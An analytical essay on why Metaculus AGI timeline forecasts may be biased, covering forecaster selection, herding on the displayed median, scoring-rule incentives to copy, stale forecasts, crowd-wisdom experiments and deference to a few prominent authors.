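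These data can't show whether people who return to an AGI question expect earlier dates than people who don't. Metaculus could check by comparing the latest forecasts of frequent and infrequent updaters, and by computing the median with every user weighted equally. If the equal-weight median were later, that might be because the older forecasts came from people who always expected AGI later, or because those forecasts were made before the last few years of AI progress.

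### Do optimists enter the field?

AI Impacts, a group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, makes a related argument about researchers in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. It starts from the idea that a person's view of AI depends partly on knowledge and partly on other things, such as general optimism, which here means expecting fast progress. People who start out optimistic are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic are more likely to work on AGI in particular. Experts would therefore expect AGI sooner than a random group of people who had become equally well informed.

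AI Impacts estimates selection bias among forecasters using the MIRI dataset, a collection of past predictions. The median AGI researcher in the dataset expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers also gave earlier dates than people outside the field, but those samples were small and ambiguous. AI Impacts treats these gaps as rough upper limits on the bias, since expertise could account for some or all of them. It concludes that the bias is probably on the scale of decades.

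When two groups' forecasts differ, the smaller group's average is further from the average of everyone. If AGI researchers were 5% of all AI researchers and expected AGI 20 years earlier than the rest, the average across the whole field would be one year earlier than the majority's and 19 years later than the AGI researchers'. This becomes a problem for a collection of forecasts when the small group makes a large share of them. Of the 41 statements since 2000 that AI Impacts counted in the dataset, 13 came from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers.

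The mechanism plausibly applies to forecasting platforms too, but the number doesn't carry over. Becoming an AI researcher takes years, and few people would do it to work on something they thought was a century away. Drawing a curve on Metaculus takes a few minutes, so sceptics can easily take part, which should make selection weaker. But Metaculus users choose each question separately, whereas AI researchers choose a whole field, so a user's interest in AGI itself more directly affects whether they answer.

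AI Impacts could compare groups because its dataset records who made each prediction. The equivalent for Metaculus would be to compare users who answered the AGI question with active users who ignored it. The platform could invite a random sample of people who forecast only on elections or epidemics and pay them to give a date. Without a comparison like this, nobody can measure the gap between the groups, and adjusting anyone's forecast by "decades" to correct for optimism would be a guess.

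Recent experience also complicates the idea that selected groups are too optimistic. In Todd's 18-month comparison, AI experts had been too cautious, and even company leaders, the group most likely to be selected for optimism, had overshot only slightly. This is consistent with AI Impacts, because experts can lean towards earlier dates than similarly informed people and still underestimate progress over a fast 18 months. But it shows that how a group was selected isn't enough to predict whether its forecasts will be too early or too late.

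### The charge of insularity

A harsher criticism is that the people who talk most about near-term AGI are an insular subculture. On this view, they punish disagreement, dismiss even gentle criticism, and repeat shorter and shorter timelines to each other until the repetition starts to feel like evidence.

The history of the Metaculus medians only partly fits this description. In April 2022, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum reported that the AGI date had moved earlier by six years. The title of another post, from March 2023, gave the platform's forecast as weak AGI in two years and AGI in ten, or roughly 2025 and 2033. By October 2025, the weak AGI date had moved later, to 2027, while the AGI date was still 2033. Over the following year, the date on the stricter AGI question moved earlier by more than two years. If forecasters had only ever persuaded each other to shorten their timelines,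 the weak AGI date wouldn't have moved two years later, and the AGI date wouldn't have stayed the same for two and a half years. The number of years remaining until AGI did shrink over those two and a half years, but only because time passed while the forecast date stayed the same.

Insularity could still affect who takes part. If people who forecast later dates are treated coldly on the forums, some of them will leave, and if they also stop forecasting, their old forecasts gradually lose weight in the median. Those who remain might each have sound reasons for their views and still be an unrepresentative group. This pressure is probably weaker on Metaculus than on a discussion forum, because dissenters can submit a forecast without having to defend it.

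Defenders of community forecasts can accept that the forecasters are self-selected but argue that they are also better informed. Someone who has followed AI closely for five years is more likely to have strong feelings about it, but also more likely to know what current systems can do. Most people would ask a doctor about a rash for the same reason, even though doctors aren't a random sample of the public.

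Some evidence suggests that Metaculus forecasters forecast well. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) calls them an "elite population", citing the community's Brier score of 0.084. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25. The best language model in the study scored 0.161 on the same questions.

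This is stronger evidence for the accuracy of the platform's combined forecast than for the skill of its individual users. A crowd can score well even when most of its members are mediocre forecasters, so a good community score doesn't show that the typical user is an expert. The people who answered those questions also may not be the ones who forecast on AGI. And because the study compared the community with language models, its scores don't show how much better informed users are than other people.

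Weighing the reply requires separating what people learn by following AI from what made them follow it. Comparing Metaculus users with the general public can't do this, because the two groups differ in both respects. A better test would be to pay randomly chosen people to study AI for a few months, using material from both sceptics and enthusiasts, and then ask them when they expect AGI. If their forecasts ended up near 2030, the pool's knowledge could explain its early median, but selection would be a more likely explanation if they stayed decades later. Critics and defenders would probably still disagree about the choice of study material.

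## Herding on the visible median: scoring rules and platform data

When people answer an AGI question, seeing the median on the page can lead them to move their forecasts towards it. This is called herding when they do it for reasons other than new evidence. They might herd out of modesty or laziness, or because it earns them points.

### When copying pays

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen prove that someone who knows nothing about a question can score better by entering the average forecast than by leaving it blank. Their proof uses a relative Brier score, which is a forecaster's Brier score minus the other forecasters' average. A lower relative score is better, and a blank scores zero.

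Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 30%, 60% and 90%, and a fourth copies the average, 60%.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| The three Brier scores | 0.49, 0.16, 0.01 | 0.09, 0.36, 0.81 |
| Their average | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| The copier's Brier score | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| The copier's relative score | −0.06 | −0.06 |

Copying scores 0.06 better than leaving the question blank, whatever the outcome. This gap equals the variance of the three forecasts, because the squared error of an average is always lower than the average squared error by the variance. Copying therefore helps most when the other forecasters disagree most.

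The proof depends on comparing the copier with other individuals. If a platform instead subtracts the aggregate's score, the copier gets zero, the same as someone who made no forecast. The guarantee also fails for medians. If the three forecasts were 10%, 10% and 70%, copying the 10% median would give a relative score, where lower is better, of −0.16 if the event didn't happen and +0.24 if it did. The copier would lose on average if the true chance were above 40%.

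Sempere and Lawsen also guessed how high a user could rank on Metaculus by copying the median, at a time when the site's points rewarded people for answering many questions. One of them, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought a new user could enter the median "with no thought" and reach the top 100 within a few months. This was an expert's opinion, not an experimental result, but they did find that at least one of the ten highest-ranked users had been less accurate per question than the community prediction, so answering many questions could make up for some lack of accuracy.

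They didn't think all copying was harmful. Entering the exact median on hundreds of questions soon gets boring, and a newcomer who starts from the median and adjusts it slightly may improve the crowd's forecast.

Prizes that go only to the top few places can push forecasters away from the median, because they have to stand out from the crowd to win. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one player knew the true probability distributions and competed against 30 others. This player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 16.2% of the time after distorting one forecast.

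### What Metaculus changed in 2023

In November 2023, Metaculus replaced its old points with two scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, and the Peer score compares it with other people's forecasts. The company said one leaderboard would add up Baseline scores to recognise people who answer many questions, and another would average Peer scores to recognise people who research a few questions deeply.

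Copying can earn points on both. Under the Metaculus formula, someone who enters 80% on a yes-or-no question can expect a Baseline score of +28 if 80% is the true chance. A user who copied well-calibrated medians of 80% on a hundred questions from the day they opened could expect about 2,800 points without doing any research.

A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Their Peer score is 100 times the average difference between their log score and everyone else's. In the example with forecasts of 30%, 60% and 90%, the copier's Peer score is about +10 if the event happens and +28 if it doesn't, so Sempere and Lawsen's argument also applies to the new score. In an essay about the redesign, Metaculus thanked Sempere for first suggesting the idea behind Peer scores.

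Tournaments had previously used a Relative score, which compared each forecast with the median. A copier got zero, which beat most people, because most had negative scores. Metaculus said many users found negative scores demoralising, which was one reason for the change. On any single question, the old and new scores rank people in nearly the same order, since both subtract a benchmark from the same log score. But a copier now usually gains points with each extra question instead of staying at zero.

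Metaculus says in its FAQ that a user "could get decent scores by just copying the Community Prediction at all times". When a forum reader objected that people could collect endless points this way, staff agreed that constant copying would earn a high Baseline ranking. They said they were watching for it and were considering accuracy measures that ignore forecasts at or near the median.

Tournament prizes give forecasters less reason to copy. Since March 2024, each person's share of the prize money has been proportional to the square of their total Peer score. If a copier finishes with 100 points and a good independent forecaster with 300, the independent forecaster gets nine times as much.

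### Hidden periods

The main protection against copying is to hide the median when a question opens. According to Metaculus, the hidden period usually lasts two or three days, but can last weeks in some tournaments. Forecasters have to rely on their own research during that time. Some tournaments also give this period extra weight, so a forecaster who waits for the median can lose half or all of the credit for the question. Metaculus explains that a simple bot answering 50% until the reveal will score quite poorly, which lets skilled forecasters build a lead.

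Metaculus has also floated a leaderboard that would count only the last forecast made before the reveal. Its FAQ now describes a "spot" score that normally does this for a single question. Such a leaderboard would remove the reward for copying after the reveal.

None of this helps much with the AGI questions, whose hidden periods ended long ago. The forecasts from those periods would be useful for research, since they came from people who hadn't seen the median, but they are six years old and predate most of the recent progress in AI.

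### A score that arrives decades late

On an AGI question, points give forecasters only a weak reason to copy the visible median or to be accurate, because the points may not arrive for decades.

Metaculus averages each score over a question's whole scheduled life. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. Suppose an AGI question opened in 2020, is due to close in 2200 (roughly where the date range on the AGI questions ends) and resolves in 2030. Forecasters can earn points in only 10 of its 180 years. A copier with a Peer score of +20 throughout those ten years would end up with 1.1 points, and an expert with a score of +60 would get 3.3.

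The zeros prevent a bias towards early dates. Sempere and Lawsen describe a scoring rule, used on other platforms, that leaves them out. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. Under that rule, the best strategy is to enter 74% for the first two weeks, because an early "yes" means the question is scored over those two weeks at most. An AGI question scored this way would reward people for always saying that AGI was about to arrive.

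Rankings don't come any sooner. Metaculus groups questions into periods of one, two, five, ten or more years by their scheduled closing dates, according to its *Medals FAQ*. A question that closes early stays in its original group. An AGI question scheduled to close in 2200 would therefore count towards an accuracy medal that nobody alive today is likely to receive, even if AGI arrived next year.

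Some forecasters discount scores they would receive years later. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked user of the platform CSET-Foretell who was forecasting whether the US government would sue a big technology company. He wrote that he would get a lot of points if it did, but that otherwise the question would take about five years to resolve, and by then he probably wouldn't care about his predictions. On an AGI question, a forecaster who thought this way might give too much probability to the next few years, because only an early arrival could earn them points while they still cared.

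People probably forecast AGI mainly because the question interests them or because they want to influence a widely quoted number. They have little to gain from copying the median, but if they copy it out of habit or modesty, they won't lose much either.

### Looking for herding in past forecasts

Data from 626 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, all with horizons of less than a year, give some idea of how forecasters actually behave, which we can't infer from incentives. If newcomers had been copying the median, the forecasts should have bunched together as more people answered. The figures below come from the first quarter of each question's life, which limits the effect of later news.

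| Number of forecasters | Width of the middle half of forecasts | Average move of the median since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.6 points | |
| 4 | 22.2 points | 11.6 points |
| 8 | 21.1 points | 9.4 points |
| 16 | 20.5 points | 7.2 points |
| 32 | 20.9 points | 7.4 points |

The middle half of forecasts stayed about 21 percentage points wide as the number of forecasters grew from 4 to 32. This rules out copying on a large scale. If forecasts follow a normal distribution and a third of users replace theirs with the exact median, the middle half becomes about half as wide. If only one user in twenty does so, it narrows by about 6%, which matches the drop from 22.2 to 20.9 points. The data are therefore consistent with either a little copying or none.

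A constant width is also consistent with milder herding by everyone. Suppose the middle half of people's private opinions spans 42 points, and each person enters a number halfway between their own opinion and the median. The middle half of the forecasts would then span about 21 points, whether there were 8 people or 800. The constant width suggests only that herding didn't get stronger as the crowd grew.

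Quartiles are unreliable in tiny groups, and one common way of calculating them makes a sample of four look about a quarter narrower than a sample of 32 from the same normal distribution. If the quartiles in the table were calculated this way, the measured width should have grown as people joined, and its failure to grow would be a sign of herding.

The movements of the median show less sign of herding. Metaculus has given the nth oldest forecast a weight proportional to e^√n. If every newcomer on these questions had been independent, an average with those weights would have moved by 11.6, 9.3, 7.6 and 6.3 points from row to row (taking the first figure from the data). The actual moves were 11.6, 9.4, 7.2 and 7.4. If more and more newcomers had copied the median, the later moves should have been smaller.

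The direction of one move also didn't predict the direction of the next. If early forecasts had pulled later forecasters in the same direction, a rise would usually have been followed by another rise.

### Exact copies and larger crowds

A follow-up looked at the exact numbers people entered. Users strongly prefer multiples of five, so a 50% forecast could easily match a 50% median by coincidence. But even on questions where the median wasn't a multiple of five, people chose the exact median unusually often. Somebody who enters 63% when the page shows a median of 63% has probably been influenced by it.

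Some exact matches are unavoidable, because the median of an odd number of equally weighted forecasts is always one of those forecasts. The finding is still the most direct sign of copying in these data. It is consistent with the stable width if only a small minority copied the median exactly.

Another follow-up tested whether large crowds were more accurate than small ones. It estimated the accuracy of the combined forecasts of random groups of different sizes, using the forecasts standing just before each question closed. Accuracy improved with group size up to about 100 forecasters. This is hard to explain if most of them were copying the visible median. That median already reflects the whole crowd's opinion, so a small group containing several copies of it would do almost as well as a large one.

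The gains were uneven, though. Across the 626 questions, doubling the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher. On 163 questions tracked as more forecasters joined, the score improved from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. Some of that improvement may have come from news that arrived in the meantime. There is even less evidence on very large crowds, since only 22 questions had at least 256 forecasters and a median that wasn't close to 0% or 100%.

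*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* found that ordinary users also improved the crowd's forecasts, even though the small groups of top forecasters beat everyone else combined.

### Why AGI questions may be different

The tests on short questions mostly cover the time when copying was hardest. One question from January 2019 had 16 forecasters within a day of opening, and four days later it had 32. If Metaculus hid the median for the first two or three days, at least half of those 32 couldn't have copied it. But on the AGI questions, the median has been visible to nearly everyone for years.

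The visible median is also likely to affect AGI forecasts more than forecasts of, say, next month's inflation, because people have less evidence of their own. For inflation, they can look up the latest figure and see how much it usually changes. Almost nobody has comparable evidence about the date of AGI, so even a careful forecaster may reasonably give the crowd's view a lot of weight.

AGI forecasters also lack the quick feedback that short-term questions give. Someone who copies bad medians on those questions will see their scores suffer within months and may stop.

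But copying an AGI forecast takes more effort than copying a percentage, because a user has to draw a whole curve that matches the crowd's median, quartiles and long tail. Many people probably just place the middle of their curve near the displayed date. This would be the halfway kind of herding, which a constant width can't reveal.

The follow-up on exact medians wouldn't detect this herding either. Two people who see a median of November 2030 might enter March 2030 and June 2031, and neither date would match. A better test would compare each new curve with the median on the screen when the user drew it. Even that test would need a randomised experiment to establish what users would have entered without seeing the median.

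### Stale forecasts and slow medians

The median can also change slowly when nobody is herding. Suppose important news comes out and everyone who updates their forecast does so honestly. The median still includes old forecasts from people who haven't visited the site since last year, so it changes more slowly.

Sempere and Lawsen argue that copying the median makes this worse. People who enter it on hundreds of questions for a few easy points rarely go back to update their forecasts. These old forecasts slow the aggregate's response to new information, making it "sticky".

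Recency weighting limits how much old forecasts can distort the median on busy questions. If all 1,900 forecasts on the stricter AGI question were still standing and Metaculus used the e^√n weights, the newest 60 or so would hold half of the weight. The newest 200 would hold 91%, and the oldest 950 would hold about two millionths. The median would effectively be a poll of the last few hundred people to answer. Even if their errors were independent, the 1,900 forecasts would be worth only about 170 equally weighted ones.

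Suppose news justifies moving the AGI date from 2033 to 2031, and ten existing forecasters a week update accordingly. If the forecasts are widely spread, the median will move about halfway, to 2032, once the updated forecasts carry half the weight. This takes about six weeks, but would take almost two years if all forecasts were weighted equally.

The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not on their age in days. If nobody forecasts for a year, last year's forecasts keep all of their influence, so a neglected question can have a very stale median.

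Recency weighting also gives recent copying more influence. If the last 60 people all entered the displayed median, they would hold about half of the weight, and honest forecasts from the other 1,840 could barely move the median. The copies would eventually lose their influence, but only if enough newcomers entered their own opinions.

In October, a quarter of the probability in the "weakly general" AI forecast lay on past dates, which may indicate how stale the curves are. If that quarter came entirely from old curves, and those curves put half their probability on the past, then old curves held half of the total weight. Under the same formula, only about 60 people could then have updated their forecasts. If many more had updated, some of them must also have put probability on past dates.

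To reduce staleness, Metaculus now automatically withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the user updates it or changes this setting. That is about five weeks on a question that lasts a year. On one that runs from 2020 to 2200, it is 18 years, so a forecast made in 2020 would stay until 2038.

Users can also "reaffirm" an old forecast, which resubmits the same numbers with a new date. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes this as a way to refresh forecasts that people still stand by. It is useful when a user has reconsidered the question and reached the same answer. But a user who clicks the button without thinking gives an outdated opinion the weight of a new one.

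Slow updating and herding can look identical on a chart of the median, since either can make it take months to respond to news. The new forecasts would show which is happening. If the median is 2033 and most new forecasts are near 2031, people are thinking for themselves and the old forecasts are keeping the median at the later date. If the new forecasts cluster around 2033 even though the news clearly supports 2031, the newcomers are probably herding.

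Readers can partly correct for a median that is slow to update by looking only at forecasts made since the news. This won't work for herding, because herding affects the new forecasts too. Metaculus records when people make their forecasts, so it could check whether slow updating or herding happened after a major AI report. It could also compare users who hide the median in their settings with those who leave it visible, although those who hide it may be more independent to begin with.

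## Experiments that show people other people's estimates

Experimenters can test how a visible median affects people's answers by controlling who sees the answers of others. They have done this with trivia, visual puzzles and company earnings. Seeing others' answers usually makes individuals more accurate, but it sometimes makes the crowd's combined answer worse.

### Less spread, same error

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. Each group answered six questions about Swiss geography, immigration and crime, such as the number of murders registered in 2006. Students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, all 12 answers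 on two others, and no information about others' answers on the remaining two.

Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of the students' estimates, but the group's error didn't fall significantly, and the students still became more confident. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, so an outsider who used that range to judge the uncertainty would have been more easily misled.

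The word "undermine" in the title is a little strong, because the groups didn't become less accurate. The squared error of a group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. So if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. Suppose three people guess 2034, 2038 and 2045, and the truth is 2040. If each moves halfway to their average of 2039, their typical (root-mean-square) error falls from 4.7 years to 2.5, but the average is still one year off.

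The students often got the order of magnitude wrong, which complicates the result. Their average guess for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, while the true figure is 184. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives huge guesses less influence and was 132 for this question. But they showed students the ordinary average, which was usually far too high. This pulled the groups' geometric mean, which was usually too low, up towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues think this explains a slight fall in the groups' error.

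### Hiding the consensus on a forecasting site

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran an experiment with Estimize, a website where professionals, students and other users predict companies' quarterly earnings per share. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen people. Da and Huang paired each forecast made "blind" in this way with one made within 24 hours by someone who could see the others' forecasts. They had at least 15 pairs for each of 103 earnings announcements.

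Users who could see the page were individually more accurate, by about a fifth of a cent per share, and their forecasts were 11% less spread out. But the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the truth in 62 of the 103 cases. Da and Huang put the probability of such a result by chance at less than 1 in 10,000. That looks too low, since a fair coin would land heads at least 62 times in 103 tosses about 2% of the time. The result is still decent evidence that hiding the forecasts made the average more accurate.

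In a pilot with 13 companies, blind users could revise their forecasts as soon as the site revealed the page. The average of the original forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. But blind forecasting didn't reduce the total error. The original average was closer by a total of 3.19 cents per share for the ten companies and further off by a total of 3.22 cents for the two, nearly all of it from the drug company Gilead.

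Across 104 pairs of original and revised forecasts in the pilot, users moved about halfway towards the visible consensus on average. A constant spread of forecasts on Metaculus can't rule out this kind of partial herding.

Because of these results, Estimize began hiding other forecasts from all users until they had entered their own. For the same 1,641 stocks, its consensus beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time in the year after the change. The comparison wasn't randomised, though, and for stocks with more than 30 forecasters, the rise from 62% to 67% could easily have been chance. Hiding forecasts may therefore matter less for large crowds.

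### Answering in sequence

Frey and van de Rijt (2020), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, tested whether early mistakes spread when people answer one after another, as they do in the cascade model. They ran eight laboratory sessions of 10 to 14 people, using 30 questions with two possible answers each. In one condition, people saw how many earlier participants had chosen each answer, and in the other they answered without this information. They also ran an online experiment with groups of 15 and 100.

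The table shows how often the majority was right. "Easier" questions are those that most people got right when answering alone.

| Questions and groups | Earlier answers hidden | Earlier answers visible |
|---|---|---|
| Easier, laboratory | 179 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Harder, laboratory | 14 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Harder, online groups of 100 | 9% | 30% |

On the easier questions, seeing earlier answers made individuals more accurate but also made the majority wrong more often. If 12 people answer independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is unlikely to be wrong. If the first three are wrong and the others see their answers, a wrong majority becomes much more likely.

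On the harder questions, seeing other people's answers can help. If most people would get a question wrong on their own, the majority of a large group answering independently will almost certainly be wrong too. When people can see earlier answers, a lucky run of correct ones can spread. The laboratory difference on these questions could be due to chance, and online groups of 15 showed no benefit, but the improvement in groups of 100 is more convincing.

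EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a summary from van de Rijt's university, reports that in the groups of 100, later participants eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions. But if the first few people got a difficult question wrong, the majority was still wrong after all 100 had answered.

### When influence improved the crowd

The best-known experiment on the other side is in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017). The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of candies in a jar. Of these, 1,040 were in networks of 40. They first answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own. The other 320 revised their answers without seeing anyone else's,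 which let the researchers separate the effect of social information from the effect of thinking again.

In 13 of the networks, everyone had the same number of connections. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, reports these changes between the first and third answers in those networks:

- The spread of answers fell by 43%.
- The average individual's error fell by 23%.
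- The error of the group's median fell by 12%.
- The error of the group's mean fell by 10%.

The crowd's estimates therefore became more accurate while their spread fell by almost half. Becker argues that Lorenz's experiment was too small to detect an improvement like this, so its finding of no significant change may have been a false negative.

The other 13 networks each had one person with far more connections than anyone else. That person's first guess largely determined whether the group became more accurate. The group improved if the guess lay on the same side of the group's estimate as the truth, and got worse if it lay on the other side.

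### Why the results differ

When some people revise less than others, the group's average moves toward their estimates. Suppose the true answer is 100, Ann guesses 90 and Bob guesses 50, so their average is 70. If Ann keeps 80% of her own view and Bob moves halfway to hers, Ann ends up at 82 and Bob at 70, and the average rises to 76. If Bob keeps 80% of his view and Ann moves halfway to his, Ann ends up at 70 and Bob at 58, and the average drops to 64.

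In Becker's networks, participants with larger initial errors made larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.41. Some of this is automatic, because someone whose guess is far from the truth is usually also far from their neighbours' answers and has more room to move. After Becker controlled for that distance, the correlation was 0.25. The tendency is weak for any one person, but it was enough to pull the average answer towards the answers of the more accurate people.

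Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, estimated how much weight each person gave to other people's answers and used this to identify those who resisted influence. They designed the method for tasks where most people are badly wrong and communication moves individuals even closer to the group's biased estimate.

The median can also improve because people's guesses are skewed. When people guess how many candies are in a jar, most guess too low and a few guess far too high, so the mean is higher than the median and often closer to the truth. If everyone then moves towards the mean, the median improves even if nobody has any relevant knowledge. This can't be the whole explanation for Becker's results, because seven of the 13 trials asked for percentages, which had no systematic skew, and the groups' means improved as well.

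Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls the concentration of influence the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. He co-authored the network experiment, so this isn't a separate confirmation of it. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect of concentrated influence also depends on how people's initial estimates are distributed. This makes sense, because following one person can help a group that would otherwise be far off.

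Some Estimize users had more influence than others. People gave less weight to their own information when the page included forecasts from influential users. Users gained influence by forecasting often and attracting many views, but on Da and Huang's main measure, their past accuracy made no difference.

Whether participants answered before seeing other people's estimates may explain more of the disagreement than the network does. Becker's participants all answered alone first, so their own information was already in the group when they began to revise. In the sequential experiment, later participants saw the count before giving their only answer. *Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) draws on this research to recommend collecting independent estimates first, then letting everyone take part equally in a discussion, and using the opinion the group reaches.

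How people are rewarded could matter too. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) found that rewarding people for their own accuracy made them converge and hurt the group, while rewarding them for the group's accuracy did the reverse. This doesn't explain why Lorenz and Becker got different results, since both paid people for their own accuracy, but it may be relevant to Metaculus, which also scores people individually.

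### Sharing reasons as well as numbers

Most of these experiments showed people only numbers or votes. A discussion can also pass on a fact that someone had missed, or expose a bad argument. Becker describes a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues in which discussion made groups more accurate than individuals, while written feedback didn't help. But the groups were very small, and they worked on each problem several times while the individuals answered once, so some of the gain may have come from practice. In a 2018 experiment by Navajas and colleagues, small groups that talked produced better estimates than large crowds of independent people. Participants said that explicit arguments were an important part of the discussion.

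The Good Judgment Project, which forecast geopolitical events in a tournament, provides evidence closer to real forecasting. Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to work in teams, where they could share information and explain their reasoning. The teams were more accurate. Team members got each other's reasons along with their estimates, so this doesn't show that seeing the estimates alone helps.

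Discussion doesn't reliably help either. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that earlier findings conflict because researchers assumed that communication is always helpful or always harmful. It proposes that the effect depends on how influence is spread within the group. This also applies to informal conversation, where a persuasive speaker can become the centre of the network without anyone planning it.

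The question can matter more than the factors above. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of the answers and then revise. The group's final accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from people willing to say they were undecided. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* collected more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people. It also found large differences between questions, and that social influence sometimes led to herding and made the crowd's answers worse.

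### What carries over to AGI questions

An AGI forecaster on Metaculus usually sees the median before entering a first forecast. This is closer to the sequential experiment and the old version of Estimize, where seeing other people's answers made the crowd less accurate, than to Becker's networks. Estimize's rule applies to each new user, unlike Metaculus's hidden period, so it would still work on a question that has been open for six years, although many newcomers would already know the median from the news.

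A displayed median also behaves differently from the averages in Becker's experiment. If everyone who has already forecast moves partway towards the median, the median stays the same because nobody crosses it. Newcomers can change it, but herding slows the change. Suppose the median is 2040 and newcomers would privately centre on 2032. If they move halfway towards the median, as the Estimize users did, their forecasts centre on 2036. Once these have replaced the old forecasts, the next group with the same private views centres on 2034.

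The benefit from skew may not carry over to AGI forecasts. The combined forecast has a long tail of late dates, so if forecasters moved towards the mean, the median would become later. Researchers know that people tend to guess too low with candies, but nobody knows whether the median AGI date is too early. If forecasters have been too cautious about AI, as Todd found for the previous 18 months, a later median would be less accurate.

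It's also unclear whether the best-informed AGI forecasters would be the ones who resist the crowd. Somebody who has carefully counted the candies along one side of a jar has good reason to trust their own answer. An AGI forecaster who ignores the median may know more than everyone else or may just be stubborn, and they can't yet tell which from resolved AGI questions. AGI could easily be a tricky question in the Delphi experiment's sense, since many people on both sides are confident and some of them must be wrong.

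The rise in confidence among the students in Lorenz's experiment is probably the most worrying result for anyone reading AGI medians. A forecaster who sees the crowd agree with them may forecast a narrower range of dates, even though the agreement came partly from copying. If many people do this, the published quartiles will move closer together without any new evidence, and outsiders will think the date is more certain than it is.

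The effects on accuracy in these experiments were mostly modest. If the median AGI date would otherwise be eight years off, a 10% or 12% change in that error, as in Becker's networks, would amount to less than a year. But his participants saw other people's answers only twice, within one short task. AGI forecasters can look at the same median for years without learning whether following it was a mistake, so the effect on them could be much larger.

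*Crowd Classification Problem* raises a problem with this line of research, which is that an accurate estimate can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose five people expect AGI in 2028, 2029, 2031, 2040 and 2052, and it arrives in 2034. Their median is 2031, three years early. If they all adopt their average of 2036, the median is two years late, so it is more accurate. But it has moved from before 2035 to after it, so it would now mislead someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI before 2035.

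Metaculus could run the Estimize experiment on its own AGI questions. It could hide the median from a random half of new forecasters, record their first probability curves, and then reveal the median and let them revise. Within a few months, this would show how far people move toward the median and how much seeing it narrows their curves. Nobody could tell whether the revised forecasts were more accurate until AGI arrived, but if people moved only a little, that would at least show that seeing the median isn't what makes the forecasts agree.

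## Deference to a few authors and the pull of prominent essays

Forecasters who never look at the median can still agree because they got their dates from the same writers. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that this was happening among effective altruists. Many people would name a date for AGI when asked, but few had worked one out themselves, and they rarely explained where theirs came from. Listeners then treated each date as a separate opinion, though everything the community knew might stem from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

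The figure of ten was only an example. Clarke worried that people would become too confident in their dates because they kept hearing them repeated, and that friends who talked a lot would drift towards the same date for no good reason. People who didn't say whom they trusted would also never have to defend that choice.

One reader replied that in 2018, more than a dozen people had told them AI was about to reach some threshold. When asked why, these people said that smart people they trusted believed it. The reader questioned a couple of them further and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. The dozen people provided no more evidence than Hassabis alone, though he was well placed to know.

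The damage from this kind of borrowing depends on how evenly people spread it. If everyone adopts one author's date and the authors' errors are independent, the average of a large crowd is worth

1 / (sum of the squared shares of people following each author)

independent forecasters. Ten authors with a tenth of the followers each give 10. If one author has 55% of the followers and the other nine have 5% each, the number drops to 3.1.

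### Whom forum users said they followed

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports answers collected in October 2022 from 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Each respondent named whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, suggested the survey to Clarke.

The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also funded Metaculus. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky (co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) and Holden Karnofsky (co-founder of Open Philanthropy) came next, each with at least about twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Giving more weight to first and second choices changed the order slightly but not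 the overall pattern.

Clarke also grouped people whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra, her 2020 report on AI timelines, Karnofsky and Christiano formed one group, and Yudkowsky and MIRI formed another. Kokotajlo was in a group of his own.

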